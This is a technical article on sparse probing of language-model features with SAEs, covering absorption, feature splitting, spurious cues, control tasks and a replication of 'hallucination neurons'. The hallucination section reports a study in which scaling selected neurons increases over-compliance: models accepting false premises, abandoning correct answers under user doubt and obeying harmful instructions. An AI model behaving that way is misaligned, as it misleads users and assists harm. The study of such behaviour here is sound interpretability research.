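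One latent in layer 3 detected words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", although the dense probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the S probe as the first latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Deleting it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Deleting everything it added except the part along the probe had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the latent carried information about the first letter as well as the word.

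Their general measure of absorption has four steps:

1. Use *k*-sparse probes to find the main latents for a letter.
2. Collect the words on which all of these latents are inactive but the dense probe is correct.
3. Estimate the effect of deleting each active latent on the model's answer.
4. Count a word as absorbed if one latent has a much larger effect than any other and its direction is slightly similar to the probe.

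The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the dense probe correctly identifies. It was higher in SAEs with more latents or fewer active latents per input. Some absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other language models. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, later measured absorption in SAEs trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens and found that more data did not consistently reduce it.

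The thresholds in the fourth step came from manual inspection, and the measure probably misses some cases because it does not count words whose letter is spread over several absorbing latents, or words on which the main latent fires weakly. First letters may also be unusually prone to absorption, since a word's first letter never changes and every latent for a particular word can therefore absorb it. However, absorption can reduce the sparsity penalty in the same way whenever one concept implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog".

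#### What a sparse probe misses

A 1-sparse probe for S would select the main latent, with an F1 of 0.81. The score doesn't show that the words this latent misses have their own latents, which also encode the letter. If 100 words had such latents, a probe would need 101 latents to cover all the S words. A filter would probably discard most of the 100, because each is active on only one word. If the probe did select the "short" latent, a reader who saw the latent's description might think its selection was an accident of the dataset.

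A dense probe on all the latents can still give each of these latents a positive weight. If the dense probe does much better than a sparse one, and the sparse probe's errors are concentrated on particular words, absorption is a plausible explanation. The researcher can then check which latents fire on those words.

Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few active latents per input tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, while SAEs with many tended to have the reverse. A narrow latent may therefore reflect the SAE's sparsity setting as well as how the network divides up concepts.

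### Feature splitting

A concept that has one latent in a small SAE may have several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. In a Gemma Scope SAE, one latent fired on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L".

Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by adding latents to a *k*-sparse probe one at a time. If F1 rises by more than 0.03 when the probe goes from *k* to *k* + 1 latents, they count the extra latent as part of a split. F1 rose clearly when a second latent was added for the letter L, but hardly changed for N. Splitting was more common in SAEs with fewer active latents per input.

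Splitting is easier to deal with than absorption, because a person can name both L latents and a 2-sparse probe can use them together. But someone who uses only *k* = 1 would find a capital-letter detector and might conclude that the network represents capital L as a separate concept. The number of latents in a support is weak evidence about how many parts a concept has in the network, because a different SAE may divide the concept differently.

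### Too few or too many active latents

Absorption requires one concept to imply another, but an SAE can also mix concepts that are only somewhat correlated. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) traces this mixing to the number of active latents per input.

Suppose feature A is active on 70% of the inputs that have feature B. Each feature adds a vector of length 1, and the two vectors are at right angles. If the sparsity penalty lets the SAE use only B's latent on these inputs, and that latent represents B alone, leaving out A causes an average squared error of 0.7. If B's latent also includes 0.7 of A's direction, the error is 0.3² on 70% of the inputs and 0.7² on the rest, which averages 0.21. The mixed latent reconstructs the inputs much better, but it no longer represents a single feature.

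Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with five artificial features, with an average of two active at a time. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the others. An SAE with an average of 2 active latents recovered the features. With an average of 1.8, the SAE started at the correct solution but moved away from it during training, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first. When they made the correlations negative, those latents took on a negative amount of it. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together.

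In a larger test, 11 of 50 features were active on average. When the SAE was trained with 5 active latents, every latent was a mixture of features. With 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct. The SAE trained with 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, which here would favour the wrong dictionary.

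#### Estimating the right number

Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure:

average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents.

If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions overlap and the average rises. In the test with 50 features, the average was lowest at the correct value of 11.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the average rose sharply once the number of active latents fell below about 200. Sparse probes on a benchmark of over 100 tasks also did best with around 200 active latents. They note that Kantamneni and colleagues, who built the 113-dataset benchmark, had also found worse results with few active latents. The general trend therefore appears in more than one group's SAEs.

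The measure is better at ruling out numbers of active latents that are too low than at finding the best number. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it barely changed over a wide range. There may also be no single correct number. At 750 active latents, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, perhaps because the right firing threshold differs between latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents per input, based on a quick search of public SAEs, many of which have fewer than 100. This is plausible but not well established, because the estimate of 200 comes from a few layers of two small models. The estimate also differs from the earlier results on first letters, where single latents in Gemma-2-2B had the highest F1 at about 25 to 100 active latents. The two experiments used different SAEs and concepts, and at least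 some of the later probes combined 16 latents. A researcher who plans to use sparse probes should therefore try SAEs with several numbers of active latents, including some well above 100, and compare them on validation data.

### Concepts without a latent

Some concepts have no good latent, even though a dense probe can detect them. Networks that play the board game Othello are a useful test because the state of every square is known. Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that linear probes can read the board from such a network, which researchers had first done with nonlinear probes. In a 2024 experiment, linear probes could read most of the 180 board states studied, but the best SAE had good latents for only 33.

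If a board state has no latent, a sparse probe on those latents would have to predict it from latents for other things. The state might then seem to be spread over many units, even though it has a direction that the SAE did not find. Comparing the probe with a dense one on the raw activations would reveal some of these cases, but not those where a combination of latents predicts the state well, because both probes would score highly.

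The gap can be large on artificial data. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated activations with 768 dimensions from known directions, about 60 of them active at a time. They matched each latent of a trained SAE to a true direction and averaged the cosine similarities. A TopK SAE scored 0.98 with 3,072 true directions but only 0.18 with 12,288. Random directions would score about 0.14 if each could take its best match. Recovery also worsened when some directions were active much less often than others, as is likely for concepts in ordinary text. Recovery may be easier or harder on real activations, since nobody knows how many directions a language model uses.

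### Different latents from one run to the next

If an SAE has found the network's own features, training it again should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 with SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. On Llama-3-8B, only about 30% of the latents had a counterpart in the other SAE.

Ghosh and colleagues instead varied the amount of training data, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They matched latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both matchings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The table gives the share for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents across a batch, and the ReLU SAE uses the original L1 penalty.

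| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents shared | ReLU latents shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Despite these differences, the SAEs behaved similarly. Reconstruction with 25 or 50 million training tokens was usually very close to the 500-million reference. The accuracy of 1-sparse probes was also close, and sometimes higher with less data. Two SAEs can therefore support equally accurate probes that select different latents, so high accuracy doesn't show that the selected latent is a stable feature.

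A looser match can be misleading. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same counterpart for 67% of the BatchTopK SAE's latents, but many of these pairs were not very similar. In one example from the ReLU SAEs, a latent described as firing on medical terms was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. In a high-similarity example, both latents responded to comparative adjectives.

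Ghosh and colleagues did not vary the seed, so some of the mismatch would probably remain even with equal amounts of data. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the latents that change between runs tend to lie in small subspaces that recur across runs. Two SAEs may then describe the same part of activation space with different axes. Because the sparsity of a probe depends on its axes, a probe for the same concept could need one latent in one SAE and five in the other.

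When a researcher repeats a selection on an SAE trained with another seed, it is therefore worth comparing the directions of the selected latents and the inputs that activate them, as well as the probes' accuracy.

### Massive activations and the choice of penalty

One cause of unstable latents is the massive activations described earlier, which can place most of a layer's variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE latents by how much deleting each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. The top 50 were also less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole in six of the other nine models.

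TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are. Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct the vector (10, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) can do so with a value of 10. Two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) can also do so with a value of 10 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions reconstruct the vector exactly and may fit within the limit of K latents, so the random seed can determine which one the SAE learns.

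Deleting one of the two latents leaves nothing to cancel the other's second coordinate of about 8.7. The deleted latent then looks very important, even if neither latent represents a concept. In four models, removing only the parts that normally cancel caused 88–100% of the average damage from deleting a whole top-50 latent.

An L1 penalty breaks the tie in favor of the single latent, because its values add up to 10 and the pair's add up to 20. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents with a counterpart rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. In another comparison, SAEs with the original L1 design reached 95–100% in all eight models. Paulo and Belrose had also found L1 SAEs more reproducible than TopK ones. Ghosh and colleagues found the same ranking even after filtering out extreme activations, so massive activations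 are probably not the only reason for the difference.

A researcher can also remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction, which raised the top-50 share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. For an existing SAE, leaving latents that are partly aligned with the dominant direction out of the ranking is enough, and this excluded fewer than 4% of active latents.

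These remedies matter most when a researcher chooses latents by the effect of deleting them. They made little difference to prediction. When Delisle and Tan fitted probes to 20 latents on four text-classification tasks, removing the dominant direction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. The share of reproducible latents across the whole dictionary also stayed between 44% and 68%.

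### Solving for each input separately

An SAE's encoder computes all the latents' values in a single pass. Sparse coding, an older method, instead finds the best values for each input separately by minimising

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ.

This is an L1 regression like the ones used for probes, except that the activation vector replaces the labels and the dictionary's directions are the candidates. The usual solver, FISTA, also uses repeated soft-thresholding. To learn the dictionary as well, the method alternates between finding the values and improving the directions.

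#### New combinations of known concepts

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) asks whether sparse coding copes better than probes with new combinations of concepts. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. A probe for concept 1 may then rely partly on concept 2 and fail on the new pair.

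They used artificial activations, so they knew the true directions. With those directions, FISTA let a probe reach about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When sparse coding had to learn the directions, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. At larger scales, it did worse than the linear probe. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over raw activations at any scale.

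Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the SAE's poor recovery is mainly due to its directions, many of which were substantially wrong. The encoder could also contribute, since it learns which concepts usually occur together, but recovery hardly improved when they kept the directions and replaced the encoder with FISTA.

Choi and colleagues independently ran a similar test and found that the answer depends on how good the directions are. The table shows how well the latents' values correlate with the true values in ReLU SAEs, first using the encoder's values and then using values solved for each input with the same directions.

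| True directions | Similarity of learned directions | Encoder | Solved per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A better solver corrects most of the remaining error when the directions are nearly right. It barely helps when they are wrong, which agrees with the result of Barin-Pacela and colleagues.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. On eight text-classification datasets, probes on sparse codes from Gemma-2-2B averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for raw activations. Because the test texts resembled the training texts, the experiment shows that sparse coding is practical at that size, but not that it handles new combinations of concepts better.

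#### A more consistent dictionary

Choi and colleagues developed a version of sparse coding meant to find the same dictionary in every run. After FISTA has chosen the active latents for an input, the method adds a step that refits their values without the L1 penalty, as one can refit a probe after selection. It also adds a penalty on latents that are active together and have very similar directions.

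Both steps were necessary. On Pythia-160M, plain sparse coding left 9,767 of 12,288 latents permanently inactive. Refitting eliminated the inactive latents but left 3,191 near-duplicates, which the similarity penalty then removed.

On artificial data, the method recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried, including those where SAEs failed. They also trained it with three seeds on each of two language models and two image models, and averaged the results over dictionary sizes and numbers of active latents. The similarity of matched directions between runs was 1.9% higher than for the best of six SAE designs on that measure. The agreement between their values was 13.3% higher than for the best SAE design on that second measure.

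These comparisons come from the method's developers and cover only small models. Solving for each input also adds computation to training. The artificial features were independent of one another, so the near-perfect recovery doesn't show whether the method avoids absorption or the mixing of correlated concepts, both of which depend on features occurring together.

Greater consistency did not make sparse probes more accurate either. On the 113 datasets, probes using one latent from the new dictionaries had an average AUC of 0.73 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on GPT-2, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for the best SAEs. The new dictionaries also divided some concepts more finely. In one image model, an SAE had a latent for beer bottles in general, while the new dictionary had five similar latents, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A probe for beer would probably need more latents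 from the new dictionary than from the SAE, even though the new latents are more likely to reappear in another run.

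## When selected features track the dataset instead of the concept

Even if the pool contains a clean latent for the concept, a sparse probe may not select it. The loss depends only on how well the candidates predict the labels in one dataset. If most of the positive examples happen to be short or to end in a full stop, a latent for short texts or full stops may predict those labels better than the concept's own latent.

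### Why a short probe takes shortcuts

Suppose four independent, standardised latents each carry part of a concept, and the label is half their sum, so it has variance 1. A fifth latent responds to an incidental property of the dataset, such as the formatting of the positive texts. Its correlation with the label is 0.9, and the rest of its variation is independent noise. Each of the first four latents has a correlation of only 0.5 with the label, although together they predict it perfectly.

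Exact search selects the accidental latent at *k* = 1, 2 and 3, because that latent alone explains 81% of the label's variance, while three real latents together explain 75%. The search drops it at *k* = 4. With unlimited data and λ between about 0.17 and 0.9, an L1 probe uses only the accidental latent. At λ = 0.1, it gives each real latent a weight of 0.21 and the accidental one 0.42. Raising λ to get a readable list therefore moves the probe towards the shortcut. On new data where formatting and label are unrelated, a probe that uses only the accidental latent performs at chance.

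If instead one latent carries the concept and four share the cue, the same sparsity penalty removes the cue.

Features selected for abstract behaviours are especially likely to track shortcuts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model to argue that sparse decompositions can keep simple, stable cues that accompany a behaviour while suppressing the more varied activity of the behaviour itself. They also examined SAE latents selected by contrasting reasoning text with other text. Across 22 configurations of models, layers and datasets, 45–90% of these latents fired when they inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. For the remaining latents, they used a language model to help find text without reasoning that activated the latents, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not.

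A latent that fires on an inserted token may still track the concept. The French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues studied also fires on French names in other contexts, but it seems to be mainly a French neuron. The paraphrases are stronger evidence, because a latent that stops firing when someone rewords an argument without changing its meaning is probably tracking the wording.

### Three latents with different faults

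Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. Spurious correlation is one of several ways a feature can fit the labels for the wrong reason, as single latents from the 113-dataset benchmark of Kantamneni and colleagues show.

#### A spurious cue

One latent had an AUC of 0.82 at distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, although its automatic description was about statistics and measurements. The probes used only the last token of each text, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked at those tokens and found that AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space.

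The fix is to give every text the same ending and repeat the selection. If the latent's AUC falls to about 0.5, it was detecting only the ending. Researchers can sometimes remove a cue in advance. To study languages, Gurnee and colleagues used random stretches of parliamentary documents, partly because the opening of a document can reveal the speaker's country.

Another latent was the best single predictor in four tasks. In one, the label appears to be whether a text is short, and the latent had an AUC of 1.000. In the other three, which concern the topic of news articles, its AUC was between 0.988 and 0.991. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it classifies by length in all four, so the same latent can track the intended concept in one task and be a shortcut in another. A latent that ranks first for unrelated concepts is suspect, and researchers who probe for many concepts in one pool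 can easily check for this.

#### An unexplained association

A latent described as responding to strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation, had an AUC of 0.782 at recognising headlines from the Obama administration. This is unlikely to be luck, because every test set in the benchmark had at least 100 examples, and with only 100, the score would be nearly five standard errors above chance.

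Kantamneni and colleagues list the latent as potentially spurious, but nobody has established why it works. The source of the headlines may have formatted them differently in those years, or the news may have contained more numbers. The latent's description may also be wrong, as it was for the latent that recognised places in Italy. A researcher could count the digits in headlines from each period, then replace every digit with the same symbol and score the latent again. Until tests like these identify the cause, it is too early to delete the latent or draw conclusions from it.

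Probes with larger supports can have the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to false statements. Sparse probes did poorly, and performance rose with *k* until about 1,024, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect the probe detected the model's confusion at an unexpected word rather than falsehood.

#### A real but narrower feature

The best latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 on the same kind of prompts in French. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one, so it represents living rooms only in some languages.

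Removing the feature would be a mistake. The researcher can either narrow the claim to "living room in English" or add other languages to the training data and look for a support that covers them.

Whether a latent is a cue or a narrower feature depends on the claim it is used to support. For a task about whether a question concerns causes, the best latent responded to questions that begin with "Why", with an AUC of 0.947. Such questions do ask for causes, so the association is not accidental. But the latent would probably miss "What led to the war?", so it supports a claim about one way of asking for causes, not about causality in general.

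### Removing suspicious latents

If descriptions reveal which latents are shortcuts, removing those latents should help a probe on shifted inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three tasks where SAE probes had generalised badly. For each task, they took the eight latents with the largest mean differences and used one language model to describe them and another to rank the descriptions by relevance. They then fitted probes on the top-ranked latents, varying the number from one to eight, and tested the probes on the shifted inputs.

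Pruning from eight latents to one raised AUC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. For the third task, recognising politicians, the paper reports that AUC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning. This is almost certainly a slip for "decreases", because the paper infers from the result that the task needs all eight latents, its appendix says that pruning failed there, and the caption to the plotted results says that one dataset does not improve. If AUC did decrease, the three changes average to roughly zero.

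Even where pruning helped, the gain was small. Removing the other latents added 0.024, while the living-room latent lost 0.35 between English and French. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that spurious latents are not the main reason these probes generalise badly, and that the relevant latents themselves do not generalise.

The relevance ranking was also imperfect. It placed a latent described as responding to laboratory equipment last for "living room", yet that latent had the highest AUC of the eight on French prompts, at 0.648. The living-room latent scored 0.640, a difference far too small to matter with 300 test examples. But both scores are hard to explain, because the living-room latent does not fire on the French phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the descriptions may need work or that the French test set may have its own spurious cue.

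A latent for technical terms and computer components behaved more like a typical shortcut, with an AUC of 0.92 in English and 0.45 in French. The way Gurnee and colleagues built the dataset may explain the English score, because many of the negative examples end in "living" followed by a different word, and passages about living cells or living organisms tend to be technical.

A researcher who knows what the cue is can run a more controlled version of the experiment. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes Spurious Correlation Removal, a test that starts with a probe for a target attribute, such as profession, that also relies on a second attribute. The test removes the latents for the second attribute without retraining the probe. A high score means a few latents contain most of the cue. But the researcher must name the second attribute beforehand, and nobody had thought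 of full stops before finding the latent.

### When the latent is right and the labels are wrong

Incorrect labels can also cause a mismatch between a latent and the labels. The latent for ungrammatical text described earlier had an AUC of only 0.76 on CoLA, the standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The sentences labelled grammatical that activated it most included "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco".

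If the majority verdict of the three language models is correct and a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector of grammatical sentences would agree with only 75% of the labels. A researcher who ranked candidates by fit would prefer one that reproduced the labeling errors. The researcher can check for this by reading the examples where the latent and the label disagree, ideally without knowing which gave which answer. If the latent is usually right, the dataset needs correcting rather than the set of selected latents.

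Dense probes revealed the same faults. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a dense probe for AI-written text also gave high scores to punctuation, and that one for CoLA marked the tobacco sentence as ungrammatical. They still see an advantage in latents, which can show cues separately, whereas a dense probe's single score can blend them.

### Selection by chance

A spurious cue still predicts the label on new examples from the same source, unlike a candidate that matched the labels by luck. With 100 examples and 16,384 independent, irrelevant candidates, the largest correlation with the label is usually around 0.4. For bell-shaped values and classes of equal size, this gives a training AUC of about 0.73. With 1,000 examples, the largest correlation falls to about 0.13.

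SAE latents are zero on most inputs, so a latent can look more precise than it is by chance. Suppose a dataset has 50 positive and 50 negative examples, and a latent unrelated to the concept fires on five of them. The chance that all five are positive is about 2.8%, so in a pool of 1,000 such latents, about 28 would have perfect precision. Scoring the selected latents on a separate set of examples shows which ones were precise only by chance.

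Testing on fresh examples does not rule out every chance match between a feature and a concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with core components frozen at random values and found that sparse probes on their latents were still accurate. The paper's explanation is that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

A latent's direction can partly align with a concept's direction by chance, whatever sample is used. In a space of 100 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with any given concept direction. A latent along that direction carries some real information about the concept and will keep predicting it on new data, even though training never shaped the latent to represent anything. A good held-out score for a single latent is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned the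 concept.

### Controls with random labels and random candidates

A researcher can measure how well a probe does when its labels are random. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

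| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The restricted linear probe first compresses the activations into ten numbers. In both pairs, this restriction barely reduces accuracy on the real task and removes part of the memorisation. Hewitt and Liang tested several such limits, including an L2 penalty, but they did not test sparsity, so their results only suggest that a limit on *k* would help in the same way.

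To adapt the method to a sparse probe, the researcher has to repeat the whole selection on the random labels, including the filter and the choice of λ. Shuffling the labels across examples shows how well the search can fit noise. The held-out score should then be close to chance, and if it isn't, information has leaked between the folds. Giving each word its own random label instead tests memorisation. An SAE may have latents for individual words, which would let a probe memorise roughly one word per latent, so the control score is worth plotting against *k*.

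Critics have questioned what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned weights can solve the control task. The table returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for unseen words. If 5% of test words are unseen and 85% of those guesses are wrong, its accuracy is almost 96%. The task is also unlike real language because it gives each word only one tag, while a word like "run" can be a noun or a verb.

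*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can read word identity from the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity may be easier to read in the first layer. Control scores are safest for comparing selection methods on the same activations.

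Training a control probe on shuffled labels does not show whether the real probe relies on a spurious cue. Shuffling breaks the link between full stops and the label "AI", so the control probe would score near chance even if the real probe relied on full stops.

Random candidates show how much of the real label almost any candidate would predict. But the comparison is too lenient if they are chosen without a search, because the real candidates were chosen with one. Gurnee and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on compound words. They multiplied a layer's activations by a random matrix to get a pool of random directions, then searched that pool the same way they searched the neurons. Averaged over five pools, the best 50 directions predicted the compounds worse than the best 50 neurons. This is good evidence that the neuron axes matter for these phrases. Gurnee and colleagues think the test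 probably understates the difference, because hints in the surrounding text can help the random directions too.

### Two features that look like one

A support can be free of all these faults and still suggest a feature that the network does not have. The earlier red-triangle example shows how. Suppose one latent is 1 for red shapes and another is 1 for triangles, and a probe computes

score = red + triangle − 1.5.

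The score is 0.5 for a red triangle, −0.5 for a red circle or a blue triangle, and −1.5 for a blue circle. The probe is always right, but the pool has no latent for red triangles, so the probe itself combines color and shape.

Comparing *k* = 1 with *k* = 2 helps reveal whether a model has a dedicated "red triangle" latent or separate "red" and "triangle" latents. If the dataset has equal numbers of triangles and circles, and half of each are red, the "red" latent alone has an AUC of 0.83, and the sum of the two separate latents has an AUC of 1. A dedicated latent would reach 1 by itself. The comparison works only if the dataset includes red circles. Without them, "red" also has an AUC of 1, and a researcher might label it "red triangle".

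A jump from *k* = 1 to a larger *k* has other possible causes. Several neurons may each cover part of a broad concept, as when different neurons respond to athletes from different sports, and usually only one of them fires on a given athlete. In superposition, several polysemantic neurons fire together, as for "social security". Gurnee and colleagues note that firing together does not identify a composite concept, because neurons for red and triangle also fire together on a red triangle. The inputs that activate each neuron separately are more informative. If one neuron fires on all red things and the other on all triangles, the concept is composite, whereas unrelated inputs suggest superposition.

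In that case, the layer represents "red" and "triangle", and a probe can combine them. The network may also combine them in a later layer. A neuron that computes ReLU(red + triangle − 1) outputs 1 for red triangles and 0 for the other three color-shape combinations. If such a neuron exists, a 1-sparse probe on that later layer should find it, as long as the examples include red circles and blue triangles.

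## Testing a selection: the case of hallucination neurons

A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible but false answer. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that an L1 probe can predict hallucinations from fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, and that changing those neurons changes the model's behaviour. Other groups have since repeated parts of the work, and one designed its checks to target the known weaknesses of L1 selection.

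### The original selection

Gao and colleagues asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times per question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without refusing. Keeping only consistent results removes lucky guesses and occasional slips. They then had another language model mark the words that contain the answer, because most words in a response such as "The answer is Paris" carry no factual claim.

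For each neuron and token, they computed a contribution score:

contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the vector its whole MLP block adds.

They averaged the scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens, so each response gave two training examples. Only the answer tokens of false responses counted as positives. The other tokens from the same responses counted as negatives, which discourages the probe from choosing neurons that are active throughout a response.

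They fitted an L1 logistic regression to all the neurons and kept those with positive weights, for which a larger contribution predicts a false answer. They chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The second accuracy is higher when suppressing the neurons does less harm to the model's answers, so the selection did not depend on prediction alone.

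In six models, the method selected between 0.001% and 0.035% of the neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, it selected about 35 of 348,160. For three of the models, the table shows the accuracy of the selected neurons and of the same number of random neurons. All the probes were trained on TriviaQA. NQ-Open contains questions people typed into a search engine, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the questions in the last column are about entities that do not exist. Each test set has equal numbers of true and false responses, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

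| Model | Neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | selected | 76.9% | 70.7% | 71.0% | 71.9% |
| | random | 62.0% | 59.7% | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | selected | 78.4% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 91.1% |
| | random | 61.7% | 56.1% | 59.4% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | selected | 70.1% | 63.3% | 66.0% | 43.1% |
| | random | 56.1% | 53.0% | 52.9% | 50.6% |

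The selected neurons outperformed random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the six models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where the selected neurons did worse than guessing. Random neurons are a lenient baseline, but they sometimes did surprisingly well. In Mistral-7B they reached 80.9% on invented entities, presumably because the truthful responses there are refusals, which differ from answers in many ways.

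### Scaling the neurons

Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons influence behaviour by multiplying their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was running. They measured four behaviours that they call over-compliance: accepting a false premise, following misleading information in the prompt, abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it, and obeying harmful instructions.

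Compliance generally rose with the factor. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or about 9 and 7 points over the whole range. The rise was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, the tendency to abandon correct answers first increased and then fell.

They conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, of which hallucination is one result. The evidence is incomplete. Their main text and methods describe no run in which they scaled random neurons, so some of the change could come from disturbing the model. They also did not show that suppressing the neurons makes answers more truthful, and they say that simply suppressing or amplifying them is not enough for effective control.

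### Repeating the detection

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B, with a separate probe for each of the three question datasets. In Gemma 3 4B, the probes selected nine neurons for TriviaQA (AUC 0.811), eight for BioASQ (AUC 0.974) and four for NQ-Open (AUC 0.628).

They describe these results as exceeding the original ones, but the comparison does not work. The original "gap" they quote for TriviaQA, 0.149, is the accuracy of selected neurons minus that of random neurons. It matches the Gemma-3-4B row above, although the audit attributes it to a different model family. The audit's own gap of 0.311 is an AUC minus 0.5. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false responses, allows a fairer comparison. Here both probes learned from TriviaQA:

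| Test set | Original accuracy | Balanced accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |

The detection result replicates, but it is weaker on two of the three datasets. The smaller number of neurons may partly explain the difference.

The audit also changed what the probe had to detect. Gao and colleagues excluded questions that a model refused to answer. Cavus and colleagues counted a refusal as an incorrect response, so ten refusals in a row would be labeled "hallucinated". Their probes may therefore partly detect refusals. Cavus and colleagues also kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, whereas the original study kept only those with positive weights. A neuron with a negative weight is more active when the answer is true, so "hallucination neuron" is an odd name for it, and suppressing the whole set also suppresses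 neurons associated with true answers.

### The five checks

The audit's five checks test whether any other neurons could have served the same purpose as the selected ones. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B. For the checks on TriviaQA, Cavus and colleagues used a separate run that selected ten neurons, bringing the total to 22.

| Check | Sign of a problem | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
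|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | more than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Overlap between bootstrap fits (Jaccard) | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Agreement between L1 and L2 rankings | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Accuracy after suppression, against random neurons | no larger effect | 47.2% against 48.2% | not run | not run |
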